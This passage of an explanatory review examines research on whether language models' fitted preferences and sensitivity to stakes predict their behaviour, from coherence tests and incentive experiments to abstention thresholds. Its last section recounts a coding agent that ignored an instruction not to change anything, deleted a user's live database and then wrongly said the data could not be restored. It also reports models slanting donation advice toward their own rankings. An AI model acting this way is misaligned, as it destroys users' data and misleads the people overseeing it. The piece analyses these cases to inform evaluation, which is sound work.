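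In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the original outcomes and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, in small steps. They compared each outcome and its six variants with the same 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so the share of comparisons an outcome wins should never fall as it improves.

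| Model | Ladders that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't automatically improve with capability. Their comparison covers a narrower range of model sizes than the earlier study, which included models with as few as half a billion parameters, so coherence may rise steeply with size at first and then level off.

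A ladder fails if its win rate dips even slightly at any step. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so even a 25% pass rate is far above chance. But a ladder also passes if its win rate never changes. If the other outcome is saving thousands of lives, a model may reject all seven steps every time. That pass would not show whether the model noticed the improvements.

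In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The order of the 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same across tasks, but the exchange rates between them, such as how many lives in one region are worth one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

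The way researchers calculate exchange rates makes them sensitive to small changes in fitted utility. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of N units of something with a curve, a × ln(N) + b. If a is 1 for lives in two countries and b differs by 2.3, ten lives in one country have the same utility as one in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. They used this method to get their best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In the example above, increasing the difference in b by only 0.9 multiplies the exchange rate by about 2.5. A change of context could therefore change the exchange rate greatly while barely changing the ranking.

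The models in the second study may have been predicting what a Reddit user or a pupil would write instead of acting on values of their own. That would explain the shifts even if the models' values are coherent. But this explanation wouldn't help anyone predict what a model will do, since people nearly always give a model a task.

Some developers want to use a language model's judgements as the utility model for a separate agent, for example by asking how much a particular customer would pay for each flight and then choosing the flight with the highest estimated utility. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models' judgements about a person's preferences, rather than the models' own, for flights, apartments and hotels. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. An agent that relied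 on these judgements would have a built-in utility model, but its numbers would depend on which questions the designers asked.

### From answers to actions

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers read this as a sign that models use their utilities to guide decisions. But a model that names a painting is still only stating a preference, and no painting was at risk. *AI Revealed Preferences* makes the same objection to research that counts choices in imaginary dilemmas as revealed preferences when the model had no reason to think the dilemma was real.

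Choices in games are a little closer to action. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict what the models do in the last round of several games. The last round has no later moves to plan for, so a failure to plan ahead can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model ended up with. Errors about the partner's money and the environment varied by game and model.

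*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to choose between collecting coins and reading the kind of letters they preferred. A model that gives up coins to read what it likes seems to be acting on a preference. The researchers acknowledge that some models may only have been collecting coins, but reply that the models would then all have behaved alike, and the models behaved differently. But models might also differ because some are better at working out how to get coins.

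### Preferred outcomes as rewards

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder to get what they want, as people usually do. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and government policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

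The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece in each of the 8,400 pairs was better, without seeing what either prompt had promised.

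| First version against second | Pairs won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort against no such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" (and so on) | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

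Offering a preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. Asking for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It also lengthened reports on technical failures by 66 words on average, compared with fewer than two when the prompt offered a preferred outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations for why preferred outcomes didn't lead to better work. The models could have done better, because asking for effort beat a prompt that already promised money for a children's hospital, while preferred outcomes did no better than that prompt. The utilities also didn't seem to be too close together, since a wider gap between the two outcomes didn't lead to more wins. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

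### What the null result leaves open

The result rules out an average effect close to that of asking for effort, but not a small one, since the interval extends to 53.6%. It also doesn't rule out an effect for a few kinds of outcome. A summary of the work, *do llms have desires*, mentions one significant result among the widest utility gaps, which came entirely from the policies. This was probably because models did worse work for policies they disliked, rather than better work for those they liked.

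A model might also have disbelieved the prompt. A sponsor who saves a thousand people because of a winning essay is hard to take seriously, and an agent certain that the offer is fake has no reason to respond to it. The researchers answer that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The second point is stronger, because training can make a model cautious when a prompt mentions biological weapons, whether or not it believes that anyone will build them.

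Even a model that cared about the outcomes would need a reason to try less hard for the one it prefers less. If extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.1, and the two outcomes are worth 10 and 2, the effort brings an expected gain of 1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. If making the effort lowers the model's utility by 0.5, the model should try harder only for the preferred outcome. If the effort doesn't lower its utility, the model should do its best for both, and the judges should find no difference. But such a model would already have been doing its best, and the request for effort showed that these models weren't.

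Training could also explain the result, since developers reward models for helping people whatever the cause. A good translator likewise works equally hard for every client, but still has preferences that show in which jobs they accept and which charities they support. The experiment tested how well models worked on a fixed task, so it provides little evidence of what they would do if they could pick the task or advise somebody else. All the models had also been through this kind of training, and *do llms have desires* notes that nobody had tried the test on models without it.

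Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't work as incentives, and that an alarming preference found through paired choices isn't necessarily a danger. They have good evidence for the first claim, but the second needs more care, because a preference can do harm without making a model work harder.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured five models' preferences among 72 organisations and similar entities, then asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The correlation between the models' preferences and their advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. The correlation between their preferences and how they divided $100,000 among 36 entities was between 0.80 and 0.91.

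Asking where a user should donate is close to asking which entity the model prefers, so high correlations are not surprising. They still matter, because users get advice that reflects the model's ranking without having asked for it. The models were also more likely to refuse to advise on entities they ranked low. When three of the models declined to advise on entities they ranked high, they nearly always called the donation a personal decision, but for entities they ranked low, they often appealed to neutrality.

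The models' preferences, however, had little measurable effect on how well they performed tasks. Slama and colleagues told the models that a user would donate the prize from a reading test to one of the 72 entities. Two models scored slightly higher when the prize would go to entities they preferred, one scored slightly lower and two showed no clear relationship. The largest difference was less than one percentage point. On harder tasks that required the models to use tools, they found no effect of preferences, but they compared only ten entities and could have missed a small effect.

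They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and suspect that the results reflect associations learned from text more than any pursuit of goals. They also measured only correlations. One could test for causation by changing a model's preference for one charity, through training or by steering its activations, and checking whether its advice changed to match.

Together, the two studies suggest that fitted utilities predict a model's behaviour well when its task is to compare outcomes, but poorly when an outcome is a reward for doing something else. Fitted utilities therefore matter for a model that recommends treatments or allocates grants, since those tasks involve comparing outcomes.

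### When to answer and when to abstain

Stakes are easier to test than preferences, because a researcher can set them. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

points from answering. This is above zero only if p(1 + c) is greater than c, so the model should answer only when

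p > c ÷ (1 + c).

The threshold is 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making.

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The penalty is the same as Russell's stakes ratio, so the test shows whether a model responds to the relative size of a loss. That relative size is all the model needs to make this choice.

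Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this teaches models to guess. They proposed that every test's instructions state a confidence threshold for answering and the matching penalty for wrong answers. A model told to "answer only if you are more than 75% confident" doesn't have to work out the threshold from the penalty, but it still has to estimate its confidence and act on it.

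Experiments suggest that models don't adjust their threshold for answering enough when the stakes change. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) kept the questions the same and varied the points for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Models answered too often when the penalty for errors was high and refused too often when it was low. This could happen if the threshold moved too little or not at all. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that several leading models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so high that abstaining was usually the best choice.

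In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, models chose better when the researchers had them answer the question, estimate their confidence and work out the expected score in separate steps. So the models could do each part of the calculation but didn't reliably combine the parts unprompted. The grid-world model that walked into walls had a similar problem.

A model can also follow the rule perfectly and still lose points. If it reports a confidence of 0.9 on questions that it gets right 70% of the time, it will answer them all when the penalty is 3, and score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average. The error is in its confidence, so telling it more about the penalty won't help unless it also learns to be less confident.

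Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), ask a model facing such choices for its probabilities and its decision, then find the penalties that would best justify the decision given those probabilities. A model that starts answering at a confidence of 0.75 acts as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3. If its instructions set the penalty at 9, it is treating errors as a third as serious as it should.

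The losses found this way are fitted utilities, like those from paired choices, and the fit assumes that the model acts on the probabilities it states. But they come from decisions under uncertainty, where the size of a loss matters, so they are more informative about stakes than a ranking of outcomes.

### Thinking longer when errors cost more

A model could also respond to a higher penalty by checking its work. How much longer it should think depends on what it would do otherwise. Suppose a model is 0.8 confident in its answer and can find out for certain whether it is right. After checking, it answers if the answer is right and abstains if it is wrong, which is worth 0.8 whatever the penalty.

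| Penalty | Best choice without checking | Expected score without checking | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | Answer | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Answer | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 9 | Abstain | 0 | 0.8 |
| 99 | Abstain | 0 | 0.8 |

The gain from checking rises until the penalty reaches 4, where the threshold passes the model's confidence, and stays at 0.8 from then on. A model is therefore right to think no longer for a penalty of 99 than for one of 9, as long as it would abstain without checking. But it should think longer for a penalty of 3 than for none, because the gain is larger.

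This suggests a way to test whether the length of a model's reasoning depends on the stakes. Researchers would keep the question fixed, change only the penalty, and count the tokens the model writes before it decides. A model that merely reacts to alarming numbers would write more each time the penalty rose, whereas the token count of a model that tracks the value of checking would level off, and sooner on questions where it was less confident. Averaging over many different questions would hide this difference, because hard questions take more tokens whatever the penalty.

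Telling a model that a task matters is a cruder test, and the results depend on the task. Before they chose their writing tasks, Zhou and Ackerman gave models standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, with a prompt that called the work extremely important and said the model's professional reputation depended on it. *do llms have desires* reports that scores didn't improve, apparently because models already perform as well as they can on such tests. A model that always performs as well as it can doesn't need to respond to the stakes to do well, but it will use as much computation on a trivial question as on a serious one of the same difficulty.

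### Deleting a live database

An agent with access to real files can do more damage than one answering test questions, and may not be able to undo it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

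The threshold rule shows why it matters whether a deletion can be undone. Suppose a correct deletion is worth 1 and asking first is worth 0. If a backup exists, a wrong deletion is worth −3 because the data has to be restored, so the agent should delete only when it is more than 75% confident that nobody needs the data. If no backup exists and a wrong deletion is worth −999, it has to be more than 99.9% confident. An agent that is 95% confident should therefore delete the data if there is a backup and ask first if there isn't. After asking, it can still delete the data later.

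The outcome of Lemkin's case alone doesn't show whether the agent recognized what was at stake. The agent may never have represented the possibility of losing live data, if the command looked like thousands of harmless ones in its training. It may have represented the possibility but misjudged it. The agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results, and an agent that believes a database is empty will expect to lose nothing by deleting it. Or its activations may have contained an accurate estimate of the danger, but the estimate had no effect on its choice.

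A bad outcome doesn't prove that a choice was bad. The delivery robot should take the short route when the chance of a flood is 1%, but if it does so every day, a flood will still catch it several times a year. Here the agent had broken an explicit instruction, so bad luck is a poor excuse, but in most accidents nobody has given such a clear order.

The agent's explanation doesn't settle the matter either. After the deletion, when it already knew the outcome and that Lemkin was angry, it wrote that it had panicked. A model can produce a plausible confession in that situation without access to what caused the action.

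To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to restore the agent to the moment before it acted and run it many times under different conditions.

| Explanation | Asked beforehand what the command would do | Told that the data are live and have no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes not represented | Doesn't mention the loss | Stops, if it can use the information |
| Stakes misjudged | Mentions the loss but calls it unlikely or small | Stops |
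| Stakes represented but ignored | Describes the loss correctly | Deletes the data anyway |

Asking an agent what would be lost if it deleted the data may prompt it to consider something it had overlooked, so researchers should ask a separate copy and let the original continue undisturbed. Even then, the copy may describe the loss correctly only because it was asked. A probe on the original could show whether it already contained information about the loss. Changing that information and watching whether the agent still deleted the data would show whether the information affected its decision.

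The most useful variation would change only whether the data has a backup. An agent that is equally ready to delete the data in both cases isn't responding to the difference in stakes, even if it warns of the danger. An agent that always asks before deleting anything would pass a test that counted only disasters, but it would interrupt its user over every temporary file.

Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application couldn't reach the live data. This protects the data whichever explanation is right. It also requires somebody to decide in advance which data are worth protecting, and the agent still has to judge for itself in situations they didn't foresee.
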